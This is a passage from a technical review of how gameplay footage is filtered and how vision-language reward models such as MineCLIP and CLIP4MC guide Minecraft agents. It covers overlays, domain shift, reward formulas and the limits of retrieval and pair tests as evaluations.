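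The next step used the frames themselves, because a title doesn't reveal a logo in the corner of the picture. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sorted frames into three classes. The training set had 2,200 frames of survival mode without artifacts, 2,200 of survival mode with artifacts such as subscribe buttons or a picture of the narrator, and 4,400 of anything else. The workers recognised survival mode by the health bar, the hunger bar and the hotbar, the row of items at the bottom of the screen. A clean frame therefore had to contain the game's own overlays and none added by the video's creator.

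The team embedded each of the 8,800 frames with a large version of CLIP and used the embeddings to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. They ran it on the videos at three frames a second and kept only videos in which at least 80 per cent of frames were clean. They then smoothed the labels by giving each frame the majority label among itself and the three frames on either side, and extracted the clean stretches of at least five seconds. This process removes a short title card from a long video, but discards an entire video if a webcam picture appears for half its length. Artifacts that appear for less than a second can remain, because the smoothing relabels up to three flagged frames in a row as clean.

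About 70,000 hours, or 26 per cent, remained after filtering. The team doesn't report how much of the loss was due to overlays and how much to other game modes. We can't infer the split from the class sizes in the training set, since their round numbers suggest that the team chose them. MineCLIP's video collection was about as long as the unfiltered one (33 years is roughly 289,000 hours) and had no such filter.

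The filter's support vector machine can only separate clean frames from frames with logos and webcam pictures if these overlays change CLIP's embeddings in a fairly consistent way. MineCLIP starts from a smaller CLIP model, so overlays probably affect its embeddings too. However, VPT gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, and changes in the embeddings need not change a reward.

### Does removing overlays help?

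The VPT team filtered the footage for simplicity and to save computation. They did not train an agent on unfiltered footage for comparison, but they expected that such an agent would probably still play well with enough data, enough computing power and a large enough model.

A later project supports that guess. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, without removing livestream chats, subscribe prompts or progress trackers. The agent could still carry out many tasks without further training on the specific game. They did hide one overlay, a picture of a gamepad that lights up to show which buttons the player is pressing. They had read the action labels from this picture, so an agent that could see it might have learned to copy the buttons and ignore the game. They didn't train a second agent on clean footage,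 so their result shows that imitation can work despite overlays, but not whether the overlays made the agent worse.

Shen, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Game2World Engine*, tested how interface overlays in training footage affect a model that generates video. They took 5,442 gameplay clips without any interface, pasted realistic overlays onto a copy of each, and fine-tuned the same small video generator separately on each set. On VideoReward, a learned scoring model, videos from the generator trained on clean clips scored 0.068 and those from the other scored −0.009. The paper describes this as an improvement of 6.83 per cent, but that number is the average of the percentage changes in three sub-scores (2.7, 18.8 and −1.0). These percentages mean little because two of the three sub-scores are negative and the scale has no natural zero.

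The scores for the training clips are more relevant to rewards, because the two sets showed identical gameplay and differed only in the overlays. VideoReward, a learned video scorer, gave the clean clips an average of −1.022 and the clips with overlays −1.061. The overlays raised the sub-score for visual quality from −0.877 to −0.807 and lowered the one for motion quality from −0.644 to −0.704. VideoReward rates how good a video is, not whether a player has completed a task, so the effect may be a different size for MineCLIP.

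Shen and colleagues also found that, in 90.8 per cent of games, the set of elements on screen varied more between situations than within the same situation. An inventory panel, for example, appears when the player wants to craft or sort items. If the footage showed such elements and the agent's frames did not, the shift would depend on behaviour, and no fixed correction could remove it. That is a good reason to leave the game's own overlays on the agent's screen.

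### Matching the agent's screen to the videos

VPT's environment builds partly on the older MineRL simulator. MineRL removes the hotbar, the health indicators and the moving hand that appears when a player attacks or uses something, but VPT's environment keeps all three. Its field of view is 70 degrees, Minecraft's default. The GUI scale, which controls the size of menus and bars, is 2, and brightness is also set to 2 to match the videos.

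On a player's computer, the operating system draws the mouse cursor on top of the game, so the cursor is missing from the picture the game itself produces. VPT's environment therefore draws a cursor in the right place whenever a menu is open, because the agent needs to see it to craft by dragging items between slots. The environment then shrinks the picture from 640 × 360 pixels to 128 × 128, the smallest size at which the team could still make out the menus.

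The team also had the agent play with a virtual mouse and keyboard at 20 steps a second, partly to reduce domain shift. The mouse has eleven settings for each direction of movement, closer together for small movements than for large ones. This lets the agent make fine corrections as people do, whereas the smallest turn available to Fan and colleagues' agent was 15 degrees. The team's agent has to open menus to craft, so its frames include crafting screens like those in the videos.

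Although MineDojo also builds on MineRL, its frames include the player's hand and the heads-up display "to reduce the gap between simulator frames and YouTube videos", according to *Observation Space*, a page of the simulator's documentation. MineCLIP's agent thus had the game's usual overlays on its screen, but not the creators' logos, webcam pictures or crafting menus. The page gives no values for brightness, field of view or GUI scale, so MineDojo's frames may still have been darker than many of the videos.

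### Random changes to colour and geometry

The contractors' recordings came from the same game engine as the agent's frames, with the same field of view and GUI scale, but they used the game's default brightness of 0. The inverse dynamics model therefore learned from darker frames than those in many of the online videos it later had to label.

Augmentation may have covered part of this difference. For each training segment of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, the VPT program picked random changes within these limits and applied them to every frame:

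| Property | Range of random change |
|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Hue | up to a fifth of the colour circle in either direction |
| Rotation | up to 2 degrees in either direction |
| Shear (slanting the picture) | up to 2 degrees in either direction |
| Size | multiplied by 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Position | up to 2 pixels in each direction |

Using the same change throughout a segment matters because a picture that shifted from frame to frame would look as if the player had moved the mouse. The list includes colour changes, unlike MineCLIP's random crops. Nothing in it imitates a logo or a webcam picture, so the team relied on the filter for these. VPT reports no experiment without augmentation and doesn't show whether a 20 per cent change in pixel brightness covers the step from 0 to 2 in the game's settings. Magne and colleagues later used similar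 colour changes, rotations of up to 5 degrees and random crops.

Researchers still use the contractors' recordings. *TaskFrame* (2026) trains a Minecraft agent on about 100 hours of them. To preserve the full field of view, it resizes the frames without cropping them. It leaves out all inventory and crafting screens, which the VPT team had taken care to reproduce.

### Signs of a remaining visual gap

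The VPT team regularly measured how well the agent predicted players' actions in two sets of video it had not trained on. Its error kept falling on the online videos but began to rise on the contractors' recordings after seven passes through the training data.

The team then compared networks with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest was the best at predicting actions in online videos and the worst at predicting the contractors' actions. The smallest showed the opposite pattern and also performed best when playing in the agent's environment. The team suggests that the larger networks relied too heavily on visual peculiarities of web video.

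Fine-tuning gave this idea some support. The team briefly trained all three networks on recordings of contractors building houses. The order reversed, and the largest network now played best. It also became the best at predicting actions in contractor recordings left out of the fine-tuning. The improvement took only a few training steps, which seems more like adjusting to a new look than learning to play.

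The team calls the investigation inconclusive, and other explanations remain possible. The contractors may play differently from people who publish videos. Their recordings also include the true key presses, while the labels for online videos are predicted by the inverse dynamics model. A network could adjust quickly to either difference. The comparison of network sizes rests on one training run per size, and the largest network made twice as many passes through the data.

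If the team's explanation is right, it also matters for reward models. Someone who compares two of them on held-out YouTube clips could pick the larger one and get worse scores on the agent's frames.

### What players do, and how often they do nothing

VPT defines a null action as a time step without a key press or mouse movement. Null actions make up 35 per cent of players' time steps, because players wait for something in the game to finish, pause between actions or get up for a glass of water.

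Null actions often made up more than 95 per cent of the early agents' actions, so the team deleted frames with null actions from the training data. It tried removing every null action, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. Deleting null actions generally helped and increased all crafting rates. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two, but the team discovered this only after training its largest networks.

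Some of the idleness arose because an early design of the network chose whether to press each key separately. Suppose half of all players walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop an item. The best the network can do is press each of the four keys with a probability of one half. It then presses none of them one time in 16, a null action that no player took, and produces either of the real combinations only one time in eight. Agents of this design chose many null actions even when the training data contained none. The later design chooses one of 8,461 key combinations and chooses the mouse direction separately.

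If each of an agent's actions were null with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, 44 per cent of 16-frame windows would contain no action (0.95¹⁶ = 0.44). Many of these windows would consist of nearly identical frames, which are unusual in MineCLIP's training clips.

Deleting pauses makes sense when training an agent to imitate players, because the agent shouldn't learn to pause. It could harm a reward model, though, because the model has to recognise that an agent standing next to a sheep is not shearing it. It is more likely to recognise this if its training clips include players standing still.

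Magne and colleagues saw the same habit in other games. When they trained on all 71,000 hours of their raw video, the agent predicted null actions too often. They therefore kept only stretches in which the player used a button or joystick in at least half of the time steps, which left 55 per cent of the video.

Players also divide their active time unevenly. Only 3.2 per cent of the segments in the recordings that *TaskFrame* uses show combat, so the training program repeats these segments six times. Without this repetition, a reward model would be trained on few examples of fighting, even though footage of an agent whose task is to fight a zombie should show little else.

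The VPT agent did not behave like a person, even though its screen and controls matched a human player's. In an hour of play, the contractors made an average of 5.44 crafting tables, one of the first things a player needs. The agent made 0.19 after training on the 70,000 hours of filtered video, before any fine-tuning. Its frames looked much like a human player's, but it rarely reached states a competent player reaches within minutes.

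### The same work on desktop recordings

Software tutorials on YouTube offer similar material for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 55,000 of these videos, about 10,000 hours, to train an agent by imitation. This work also concerns the footage and involves no reward model.

Their written standards cover several of the differences found in Minecraft. Webcam pictures and titles may take up at most a tenth of the screen. Videos are unsuitable if they often zoom in and out or were filmed by pointing a camera at a monitor. No video may be more than five years old, because the look of software changes.

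The automatic filter, ScreenFilter, looks for the mouse cursor. Lu and colleagues trained it on 15,000 images made by pasting cursors onto screenshots. It checks one or two frames a second and keeps stretches of at least six seconds in which at least 80 per cent of the frames contain a cursor, bridging gaps of up to two seconds. In a test on new images, 91 per cent of its detections were correct and it found 89 per cent of the cursors. It kept 7,377 of the 10,000 hours.

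That is 74 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for VPT, but desktop videos are not necessarily cleaner. A cursor indicates that someone is using the computer, so the filter removes slide shows and people talking to the camera, but it does not remove screen recordings with a webcam picture in the corner. The limit of a tenth of the screen is meant to restrict such overlays, but Lu and colleagues accepted whole channels if at least 80 per cent of a sample met their criteria, so some videos with larger overlays may have been included.

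Training on the filtered videos before fine-tuning on human demonstrations raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, from 9.3 to 14.1 per cent. Lu and colleagues didn't train an agent on the unfiltered videos, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from filtering.

*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) deals with overlays that are more troublesome than a logo. Tutorial makers often draw a coloured box or an arrow to show viewers where to click. A model trained on such frames can learn to look for the box without reading the interface, and then fail on a screen that has no box. A reward model could learn the same shortcut. If it associated "click the Export button" with a red box around the button, it might give a low score to an agent that clicked correctly on a clean screen.

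The T2T program takes 16 frames from each video and rejects the video if at least a quarter of them contain the outline of a coloured box, so a video with boxes in three frames can still pass. To catch highlighting and freehand marks, it also rejects videos in which typical annotation colours cover more than 15 per cent of the picture on average.

The cursor can also reveal the answer, because just before a click it usually rests on the button that the model is supposed to find. T2T uses the cursor, much as VideoAgentTrek does, to find the parts of a video in which someone is working. To avoid revealing the target, its program searches backwards from each action for the latest frame in which the layout is the same, the target is visible and the cursor is somewhere else. If no such frame exists, it keeps the original one and flags the step.

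Xie and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 350,000 examples from these videos. Its accuracy at finding the right element in screenshots of professional software rose from 50.3 to 57.9 per cent. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one trained on unfiltered tutorials, so the gain could have come mostly from the additional data.

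## CLIP4MC: better-matched clips and an agent that looked at the sky

A group at Peking University and other Chinese institutions selected videos for a reward model called CLIP4MC, much as the VPT team did for an agent that imitates players. CLIP4MC builds on MineCLIP and uses the same YouTube collection, but it learns from clips that match their sentences better. *CLIP4MC* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2023) described the first version. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) described a revised version, which also ties the score to how large the named object looks.

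### A reward that rises unreliably on the way to the target

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already pointed to a weakness in MineCLIP's reward. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, they trained Fan and colleagues' agent to collect wood, hunt cows and hunt sheep on open plains. It succeeded in 0 or 1 per cent of episodes, while Cai and colleagues' own agent, trained by imitation, succeeded in 50 to 60 per cent. They attributed the low success rate to the reward, which they said was not consistently higher when the agent moved closer to its target, but they gave no measurements to support this explanation.

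In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024), who both also worked on CLIP4MC, tested how consistently the MineCLIP reward rises as an agent gets closer to an animal. They recorded 10,000 steps of trained agents on each of four hunting tasks and computed the rank correlation between the reward and the true distance, which they read from the simulator. A value of −1 would mean that the reward always rises as the distance shrinks. They found −0.37 for cows, −0.46 for pigs, −0.54 for chickens and −0.59 for sheep.

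Jiang and Lu describe the reward as uncorrelated with distance, but their figures show a moderate correlation. Some of that correlation may reflect only whether the animal was visible, because they set the distance to infinity whenever it was out of sight. If so, the reward could be useful for finding a cow but much less so for walking up to it. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft system, has a separate reward for approaching the target, based on the distance measured by the simulator.

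### How the team cleaned the clips

The CLIP4MC team began with new transcripts, which had fewer errors and consisted of complete sentences. A program searched them for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, including plurals and compound words, and kept passages of 10 to 35 words. It then cut a 16-second video clip centred on each passage. MineCLIP's training clips had been centred on a random moment instead.

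Sixteen seconds of edited video can include a cut to another scene. The program therefore divided each clip into three parts and kept one, to exclude footage unrelated to the sentence. This produced 1.28 million pairs of clips and sentences. The team kept the better half, 640,000 pairs, which is as many as MineCLIP had.

To choose the better half, the program first selected clips in which the named object was visible and large enough. It filled any remaining places with the pairs that had the highest cosine similarity according to the official MineCLIP model.

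The official model also located the objects. Its image encoder divides a frame into 160 square patches, and with a small modification it produces an embedding for each patch instead of one for the whole frame. To find a horse, the program compares every patch with all the names on the list. It keeps a patch if "horse" has the highest cosine similarity and that similarity is at least 0.295. It then takes the largest connected group of kept patches and uses the area of a box around them as the estimated size of the horse.

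The filter thus relies on the official MineCLIP, the model that CLIP4MC was meant to improve on. If MineCLIP mistakes another animal for a horse, the mistake can affect which clips CLIP4MC learns from. None of these steps checks for webcam pictures, channel logos or unusual brightness, so the cleaning mainly concerns how well the words match the pictures.

### Tying the score to apparent size

An animal fills more of the picture as the agent approaches. The CLIP4MC team used this apparent size as a stand-in for progress on the task, and built it into the training through deliberate errors in the labels. When the named object looks small, the program sometimes swaps the clip's true sentence with a wrong one. If p is the probability of a swap, the average loss for the clip is

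L = −(1 − p) log P₀ − p log P₁

where P₀ is the softmax probability of the true sentence and P₁ that of the sentence swapped in. The value of p depends on the object's size. The team lists a size threshold of 0.02, presumably a share of the picture, which would be about three patches. It capped p at 0.5.

The formula shows how wrong labels can produce a graded score. Suppose the program picks the wrong sentence at random from K others. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the true sentence a probability of 1 − p and each wrong one p/K. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the cosine of the true sentence exceeds each of the others by

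0.01 × ln[(1 − p)K / p]

Each processor handled batches of 100 pairs, so K is 99 if the comparison stays within one batch. The margin is then 0.046 for p = 0.5, 0.068 for p = 0.1 and 0.092 for p = 0.01. A distant cow should still match a sentence about cows better than one about diamonds, but by a smaller margin than a cow that fills the screen would.

Size is a poor measure of progress on some tasks. An agent told to dig a hole, for example, has no hole to approach. The team expected no benefit on such tasks, but it did expect the cap of 0.5 to preserve what the model would otherwise learn about them. In a test of 100 episodes per agent, an agent trained on CLIP4MC's reward scored well above one that acted at random but below one trained on the official MineCLIP. The scores came from the official MineCLIP, so the test favoured the agent trained on it.

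In the first version, Ding and colleagues instead added a motion encoder that compared frames at several intervals, so that the reward would depend on what the agent did as well as what it saw.

### Large gains in hunting, little change in harvesting

The revised paper compares three reward models on eight tasks: the official MineCLIP, the same architecture retrained on the cleaned clips, and CLIP4MC, which adds the label swaps. Comparing the first two gives the effect of the new training data, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the swaps. Each result averages four training runs with different random seeds.

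The agents had to milk a cow, shear a sheep, fight a spider or a zombie, or hunt a cow, sheep, pig or chicken. They started on a plain with the right tool and the target nearby. Success earned 100 points, and at every step they also received the learned reward multiplied by 0.1.

The success rate for hunting chickens was 0 per cent with the official MineCLIP, 15.3 per cent with the retrained model and 26.1 per cent with CLIP4MC. The three models barely differed in the two harvest tasks, milking and shearing.

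One would expect this pattern if the reward's main fault concerns distance. A cow stands still to be milked, and a single action completes the task. Animals that survive a first blow run away, so the agent has to keep closing the gap. A chicken dies after one hit but is small and hard to aim at, according to Jiang and Lu.

The gain from the swaps is less certain than the gain from the data. Jiang and Lu also used another reward to train four agents to hunt chickens, and found a standard deviation of 10.9 points between runs. If CLIP4MC's runs varied as much, a 10.8-point gap between two four-run averages could easily be due to chance.

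The training settings also had a large effect. In 2023, Ding and colleagues found that agents had near-zero success rates in combat tasks with every reward model, including the team's own, and suspected that settings such as episode length were responsible. Episodes lasted 200 steps in those experiments, while the later ones allowed 500 for combat and hunting and used a simpler set of actions. In 2023 the team also chose among saved copies of its own models by how well agents trained with them performed. MineCLIP could not benefit from this selection because it had only one official version.

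### The agent that looked at the sky

The CLIP4MC team also measured the correlation between reward and the target's apparent size over 5,000 agent steps. It was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for the two MineCLIP models. The swaps thus worked as the team intended, even on an agent's frames. The two MineCLIP models differ by only 0.04, although agents learned to hunt chickens with only one of them, so the cleaned data must help mostly in some way other than strengthening this correlation.

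One possible reason CLIP4MC improves on MineCLIP is that it gives fewer high scores to irrelevant views. An agent trained with rewards from the official MineCLIP model kept looking at the sky because the model scored those frames highly. These were false positives, since an agent looking up cannot see the animal it is supposed to hunt.

A small bias can produce such a reward. The implementation in *RL-GPT* compares the task sentence with 31 negative prompts. Suppose a clip of empty sky has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the task sentence and 0.20 with each negative prompt (invented numbers). The task sentence gets a probability of 0.19. After subtracting the chance level of 1/32, the agent receives a reward of 0.16 at every step, even though the clip is unrelated to the task.

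Under the team's settings, even a perfect score at every step for looking at the sky would be worth only 10 points in total, because the learned reward is multiplied by 0.1 and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent. A kill earns 100 points, so it is worth more if it comes within the next 229 steps. The agent therefore gains more from looking at the sky only until it learns to kill, but it has little chance of learning that while it looks up.

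### Why a retrieval test can mislead

Researchers often evaluate video-text models by retrieval, in which the model must find the match for a clip or sentence among thousands of candidates. The usual measure, R@1, is the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct match first.

The CLIP4MC team released two training sets, one with pairs selected only by MineCLIP similarity and one in which clips with large visible objects had priority, as described above. The model trained on the first set was better at retrieval but worse as a reward for hunting.

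A retrieval test mostly compares clips from different videos. A model could give the same high score to every clip with a cow in it and a low score to all others. If 40 of 4,000 test clips show a cow, this model would pick the right one by chance 2.5 per cent of the time, 100 times the rate for guessing among all 4,000. As a reward for hunting, the same model would be nearly useless once a cow is in view, because it gives the same score whether the cow is ten blocks away or two.

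People recorded the test clips too. If hardly any of these clips show 16 frames of empty sky, a model can give such frames an absurd score without lowering its retrieval results. The team also drew its test pairs at random, without the final filter, so in many clips the named object is tiny or absent. Training on large objects prepares a model less well for that test, but the agent needs the model to recognise when the object becomes large.

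The first version of the paper contains a weaker example. Ding and colleagues report an R@1 of 11.9 per cent for their full model and 12.3 per cent for a simpler variant, although the full model trained better agents. With about 4,000 test pairs, the 0.4-point difference could be due to chance. The retrieval figures also come from copies of the models saved at their best R@1, while the copies used to train agents were chosen for their results on that task. Low retrieval scores still gave some warning of poor rewards. Without the similarity filter, R@1 fell to between 10.4 and 10.7 per cent, and the models failed as rewards on most tasks.

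*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* reports a more relevant test, in which models compare moments from the same task, using a simulated robot arm. The researchers recorded random and mediocre runs, formed 10,000 pairs of moments for each task, and checked whether the model gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. A general model without extra training was right 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best fine-tuned model reached 69 per cent on tasks left out of its training.

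A model can tell better moments from worse ones fairly often in this test and still fail to guide an agent through the task. In the door-opening task, the best model was right for 65 per cent of the pairs, averaged over three camera views, but its scores along successful runs had almost no correlation with time (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

### Faulty labels or unfamiliar frames?

The team attributes the agent looking at the sky to mismatched transcripts in MineCLIP's training data. If sentences about hunting were sometimes paired with clips of the sky, the model may have learned to associate the two. The problem would then be faulty training labels rather than domain shift.

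Both faults would produce the same behaviour but different scores for human footage. If the labels are the cause, the official MineCLIP should also give a high score to YouTube clips in which a player looks at the sky. If domain shift is the cause, it should score those clips sensibly and make mistakes only on the agent's version, which might be darker or consist of 16 almost identical frames. Scoring both kinds of clip against the same sentences would test this directly. One could also train two models on the same clips, one with the original transcripts and one with corrected sentences, and compare their scores on the agent's frames.

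The retrained MineCLIP comes close to this second experiment. It succeeded with chickens, where the official model had failed completely, which supports the team's explanation. This success also shows that rendering differences cannot be the whole problem, because the retrained model also learned from YouTube clips that no one had matched to the simulator's display.

But the cleaning changed the video as well as the text. The new clips show larger objects and fewer scene changes. If the program takes all 16 frames from the part of the clip it keeps, the frames are also closer together in time than MineCLIP's, which makes their spacing more like that of the agent's frames. Any of these changes could have reduced the domain shift.

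Jiang and Lu instead kept the official MineCLIP's weights and changed only how they turned its output into a reward. They used MineCLIP to find the patches that show the target, by much the same method as the data filter. Their "focal" reward is higher if these patches cover more of the picture and lie closer to its centre. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four training runs. All agents also received a reward for success.

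| Task | Focal reward | Usual MineCLIP reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 71.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 68.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Hunt a pig | 58.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Hunt a chicken | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The official model can evidently recognise these animals in the simulator well enough to guide an agent, despite bad transcripts and unfamiliar rendering. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of the usual reward, because Jiang and Lu gave it a weight of 1. The CLIP4MC team tried three weights on two tasks with three reward models, and 0.1 worked best in five of the six cases.

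The focal reward doesn't show whether labels or domain shift is the problem, because it doesn't use the parts of the input where either could cause the most error. It detects a noun, such as "chicken", without using the rest of the sentence. It also processes each frame separately, so the timing and order of the agent's frames cannot affect it.

It does make a third explanation more plausible, and this explanation also fits the agent that stared at a portal from afar. A narrator may say "cow" when the animal is on the horizon and again when it is at arm's length. Both clips match the word, so ordinary contrastive training doesn't push the model to score the nearer cow higher, even if the transcripts are accurate and the frames familiar. Jiang and Lu saw similar staring when they used MineCLIP's reward to train an agent to dig a hole. The agent dug out one block, then stood beside the hole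 and looked at it.

This could explain agents that stop at a distance, but not the one that looked at the sky, where no animal was in view. Faulty labels or domain shift could still explain that agent's behavior.

### Training without action smoothing

Fan and colleagues added a smoothing loss because they believed their agent's jerky camera spoiled MineCLIP's scores. The CLIP4MC team left out this loss and self-imitation because ordinary PPO already performed well. Their reward models were trained on human footage and scored 16 consecutive frames, as MineCLIP does, so a reward of this kind can work without smoothing.

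The team's agent had fewer ways to jerk its camera than Fan and colleagues' agent, so the result doesn't show that a jerky camera is harmless. At each step it chose one of 12 movements, only two of which turned the view sideways, by 30 degrees each. If it chose at random, it turned sideways by an average of 5 degrees per step, compared with about 30 degrees for Fan and colleagues' agent.

The simpler set of actions also made attacking a separate choice from turning, so the agent could do both in the same step. Fan and colleagues' agent had to interrupt its attack every time it turned the camera, so smoothing may have helped it mainly by reducing these interruptions.

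## A 2026 retest of MineCLIP and rewards learned from the agent's own frames

Anyone who uses the official MineCLIP without retraining it has to decide how to turn its raw score into a reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) adds several safeguards to this step. Its agent, DECKARD, learns to craft items in Minecraft. A language model predicts which items DECKARD needs first, and DECKARD then learns a separate skill for collecting each raw material, such as logs or sand. MineCLIP's score is part of the reward for these skills.

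### How DECKARD processed the score

At each step, the program averages the last 50 scores and computes

r = 0.005 × max(0, average − 21)

The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item. Nottingham and colleagues give no reasons for these choices and report no experiment without them, but the problem each step guards against is fairly clear.

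If MineCLIP multiplies cosines by about 100, as CLIP does, a score of 21 corresponds to a cosine of 0.21. Even a clip unrelated to the task sentence usually has a positive cosine, so without subtracting 21 the agent would get some reward at every step whatever it did. Averaging over 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds of play, dampens brief spikes, such as those from a camera swing. A 10-point jump lasting one step raises the average by only 0.2. Rewarding only new maxima stops an agent from collecting reward indefinitely by staring at a portal or the sky. The factor of 0.005 keeps each reward small, so an average of 28 gives 0.035, compared with 1 for the item.

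The rewards can still add up to more than the reward for the item, because the formula gives the full amount at each new maximum rather than just the increase. If the average climbs from 21 to 28 in 70 equal steps, the agent receives 1.24 in total, compared with 0.14 if it climbs in seven steps.

A fixed threshold also offers little protection against domain shift. If the look of the simulator raises every cosine by 0.03, a clip that scored 20 and earned nothing now scores 23 and can earn a reward. The rule about new maxima can also leave an agent with no reward for walking to a tree if it looked at the sky first and the sky scored higher.

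DECKARD had another advantage besides the formula, which is that its skills start from the VPT agent, trained to imitate players. Early in training, a penalty discourages them from differing too much from VPT's behaviour. DECKARD's video should therefore look more like human gameplay than video from an agent that starts with random actions. Nottingham and colleagues don't report a run without the MineCLIP reward, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

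### MineCLIP as a judge and as a reward

*VLM-AR3L* tested the official MineCLIP with almost none of these safeguards. The researchers first had it judge whether the second image in a pair showed an improvement over the first. They collected 100 pairs for each of four Minecraft tasks, and half of the pairs showed an improvement, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They then trained agents on MineCLIP's score. The table gives both results as percentages, along with those for ordinary CLIP, Gemini 2.0 Flash (a general model that answers questions about images in words) and agents rewarded only for success.

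| Task | Pairs: MineCLIP | Pairs: CLIP | Pairs: Gemini | Success rate: MineCLIP | Success rate: CLIP | Success rate: success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 45 | 50 | 82 | 11 | 59 | 84 |
| Milk a cow | 56 | 62 | 78 | 31 | 37 | 37 |
| Shear a sheep | 55 | 64 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 47 |
| Hunt a cow | 39 | 59 | 76 | 9 | 2 | 15 |

Over all 400 pairs, MineCLIP was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. As a reward, it did worse than ordinary CLIP on three of the four tasks. This appears to reverse the 2022 results, in which Fan and colleagues trained successful agents with MineCLIP but none with ordinary CLIP.

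The pair test was a poor fit for MineCLIP, which takes 16 frames as input. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers gave it single images. If they repeated each image 16 times, MineCLIP was scoring clips with no motion, and the test itself introduced a domain shift.

The labels are also uncertain. The researchers call them "pseudo" labels and don't explain where they came from. Pairs with no visible difference are labelled "no improvement". Gemini could answer that there was no difference, but a similarity score is almost always higher for one image, so it would get about half of these pairs wrong. The researchers also used the test pairs to choose the wording of Gemini's prompt. On the spider task, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 62 to 82 per cent depending on the wording. Even 62 per cent is well above MineCLIP's 45, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the gap.

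Accuracy on pairs also does not reliably predict what an agent will learn. In a robot drawer-opening task, ordinary CLIP picked the right image in only 7 of 100 pairs, yet agents trained with its rewards had an average success rate of 33 per cent.

MineCLIP and the CLIP model in the retest also differ in size and input resolution, so the retest doesn't show that training on YouTube made CLIP worse. The CLIP model has 430 million parameters and takes 336 × 336 pixel images, while MineCLIP has 160 million and takes 160 × 256 frames. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP-type models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents.

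### The raw score as the only reward

In the retest, MineCLIP returned one positive and one negative score. The program used only the positive score as the reward, without comparing it with other prompts or subtracting anything from it. Fan and colleagues had already found that an agent trained on the unprocessed softmax probability never learned to hunt cows, and the raw score is even less processed.

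If typical scores are around 21, as DECKARD's threshold suggests, the agent receives about 21 points per step even when it makes no progress on the task. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent stops receiving these points, as may have happened with DIRECT-Naive. The paper describes no success reward for the MineCLIP agents that would offset this loss. A constant reward per step would not cause this problem if all episodes were the same length.

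Ordinary CLIP's reward had the same flaw, since its cosines are usually positive too, so the flaw alone can't explain why MineCLIP did worse. But MineCLIP's rewards were probably about 100 times larger, which can disrupt training by itself.

Baumli and colleagues show that the reward formula can make a large difference even without a success signal. Using CLIP-type models without further training, they compared the agent's view with the goal and with other goals, applied a softmax to the similarity scores, and gave a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeded a threshold. The episode then ended, so the agent could not earn more by staring. In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, agents trained only on this reward also improved on the true reward. Nobody has reported using this formula with MineCLIP in Minecraft, so it is unknown whether it would have helped the agents in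 the retest.

### How much the success rates can show

Each success rate in the retest comes from three training runs with five test episodes each, and the researchers report the best saved version of the agent from each run. This makes low rates hard to interpret. If an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of episodes and the researchers test ten saved versions, the chance that at least one version succeeds in at least one of its five episodes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. That run's reported rate would then be at least 20 per cent. Such luck would produce MineCLIP's result for shearing sheep, which was 20 per cent with no variation between runs.

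The retest gives no result for an agent that acts at random, so it isn't clear whether the MineCLIP agents learned anything. The rates of 9, 11 and 31 per cent also don't quite fit the description, since fifteen episodes can only produce multiples of 1/15. Ordinary CLIP did better on three tasks, but only on the spider task is the gap large compared with the variation between runs.

### What remains of the contradiction

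The researchers warn that their results are not directly comparable with those from 2022 because they left out self-imitation. They also left out the success reward that Fan and colleagues' agents received on these tasks, and this difference probably matters at least as much.

The tasks also differed. In 2022, the agents had to pick the right animal from several kinds, and they received the picture, their position and the surrounding blocks. The agents in the retest received only the picture, but they always started in the same world with the target nearby. This made chance successes common enough for agents to learn from the success reward alone. On milking, for example, agents trained with only that reward reached 37 per cent in the retest, compared with zero in 2022.

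Differences in what the agents were rewarded for explain most of the contradiction, since MineCLIP can be a useful addition to a success signal and still be inadequate as the only reward. But a missing success signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in cow hunting Jiang and Lu kept the success reward and still got only 3.8 per cent with the usual MineCLIP reward, far below the 83.5 per cent of 2022. Self-imitation and the weight of the MineCLIP reward are the obvious candidates for the remaining difference, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

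The retest also doesn't establish that domain shift caused the poor scores. The paper attributes them to the inability of CLIP-type models to distinguish subtle visual differences. The retest did not include pairs of frames from YouTube, and MineCLIP might do just as badly on those.

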